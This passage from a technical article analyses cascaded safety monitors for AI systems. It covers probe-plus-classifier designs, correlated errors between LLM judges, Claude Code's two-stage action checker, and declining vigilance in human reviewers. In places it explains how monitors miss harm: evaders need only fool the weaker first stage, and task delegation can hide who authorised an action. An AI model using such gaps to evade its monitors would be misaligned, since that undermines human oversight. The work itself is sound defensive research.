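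Results from automated grading are less encouraging. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested models that grade essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. They checked how three general language models had judged 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, the commercial model that Raghav compared with a probe. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Cascades that sent Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

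Some of these shared errors may come from disputed labels, because human graders disagreed about most of the cases graded by several people. The study also didn't test safety monitors. But it shows that using a second model from a different company, with a different design, doesn't guarantee independent errors.

*Agentic Security* goes further, calling two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". Measurements from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contradict the strong version of this claim. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check of the agent's actions before they run. The same model performs both stages on the same input. It first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reasons through the case and decides again.

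| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage kept only about 5% of the false alarms, so reasoning corrected most of the mistakes the model had made in its quick first pass. The second stage also discarded 11% of the correct alarms on real actions and 4% of those on synthetic actions. If a second stage performed this way on the million responses, it would keep 80 real cases and about 2,350 false alarms, a precision of 3.3%. The figures for real dangerous actions are imprecise because they come from only 52 cases, so a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 30%.

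The 0.4% false-alarm rate is per action. If false alarms were independent, about a third of harmless tasks with 100 checked actions would trigger at least one. Anthropic limits the disruption from each false alarm by letting the agent try another approach after a block, and involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Escalation in deployed systems

The best-documented deployment is the probe cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on the results. The probe's escalation rate was 5.5% and the complete system's refusal rate was 0.05%, or about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals per million queries. These numbers are similar to those in the worked example.

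The second stage doesn't replace the probe's score. For escalated exchanges, the system adds the two raw scores with fixed weights:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7. A confident classifier can therefore outweigh the probe, but a strong probe score still affects the final score.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the research paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused. The figure isn't enough to calculate precision, because some or all of those refusals may have been correct.

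The table compares this system with two earlier ones. They protected different versions of Claude, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Traffic sent to second stage | Relative compute | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses testers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong classifier | – | 100% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Smaller classifier, then a strong one | about 10% | 19% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
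| Probe, then a strong classifier | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The cascades saved a lot of compute, but they didn't clearly reduce refusals compared with running one strong classifier on everything. The lower rate of weaknesses in the last row could easily be due to chance, because it is based on a single discovery.

The 2025 study gives a formula that explains the savings. If the stages cost $C_1$ and $C_2$ per exchange and the first passes on a share $f$ of harmless traffic, the average cost is

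$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the strong one, so running it on everything and escalating 10% to the strong classifier took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the strong classifier on everything. The later cascade used a probe as its first stage, which adds almost no compute, and escalated 5.5%, so its total was about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Most of the saving came from replacing the smaller classifier with the probe, since lowering the escalation rate alone would have saved only about a tenth.

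Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that sends a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. It classifies prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks. When the probe deferred about 8% of queries, the weighted error was lower than for the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). However, the error bars overlap widely, and Kramár and colleagues found the best operating points by trying many thresholds on the test data. The 8% also comes from a test set full of attacks and security questions, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 5.5% of ordinary traffic.

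They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about 2% of its cost. That result probably comes from a different setting, because deferring 8% of queries would cost at least 8% as much as running Flash on all of them, unless the deferred prompts were much shorter than average.

Skipping review when the probe's score is very high or very low reduces the number of reviews, but it makes the highest-scoring false alarms final. In the earlier noise example, a striking but harmless word scored around 8, which would exceed any reasonable upper threshold. Anthropic's system sends such a response to the second stage, where the classifier can reverse the probe's decision.

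OpenAI runs a two-stage system on all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models to prevent biological misuse. According to *Exstill* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether the topic is biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. Because the classifier checks only the topic, most of its unnecessary escalations should be ordinary biology questions, which a model that judges harm has a good chance of clearing.

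### People as reviewers

In the worked example, about one in 556 of the probe's alarms is real. Reviewing all 50,085 alarms at three minutes each would take a person about 2,500 hours. Reviewing only the 581 that the second classifier kept would take 29 hours, and one in seven would be real.

The share of flagged transcripts that are real cases may also affect how carefully people review them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. The researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more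 prompts.

These testers screened every command that needed approval instead of reviewing alarms, and the projects weren't their own. Anthropic also published the result to support making its classifier the default. Trained reviewers who know that each case has already raised an alarm may do much better. Still, the decline over a session is a reason to put a second classifier between a probe that flags many transcripts and the human reviewer, and to mix known harmful cases into the queue to check whether reviewers still catch them.

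### Missed cases and missing context

The second stage reviews only flagged transcripts, so it can't recover any cases the probe misses. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which uses a language model to check a web scanner's alerts, notes that the whole system's recall can't exceed the scanner's. In the worked example, even a perfect reviewer would catch only 90 of the 100 cases. Cunningham and colleagues add that people trying to evade a cascade only need to get its weaker model to classify a prompt as harmless.

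The operator cannot learn about these misses by reviewing flagged responses. The probe leaves about 950,000 responses unflagged, and ten of them show the behavior, so a reviewer would have to read about 95,000 randomly chosen ones to find one on average. It is more practical to estimate recall by running the probe on known harmful examples, though the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those examples resemble real misuse. For their earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing.

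A reviewer also needs enough of the transcript to judge the alarm. A command that deletes files looks dangerous on its own, but is harmless if the user asked for it 30 turns earlier. When Anthropic gave its classifier only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. A second stage that sees only the probe's highest-scoring passage is likely to make the same mistake, confirming false alarms that it could have dismissed with the full conversation.

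Missing context can also hide harm. When one agent delegates a task to another, its instructions appear where a user's request normally would. A classifier that is given only the second agent's transcript may classify the task as authorized by the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the original request is still visible.

A second-stage reviewer may do better with only part of the transcript. Anthropic's classifier now reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It did worse on a test of real dangerous actions when it also received the agent's own messages and the tool results. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's explanations to influence the verdict. The classifier still misses dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but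 wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.
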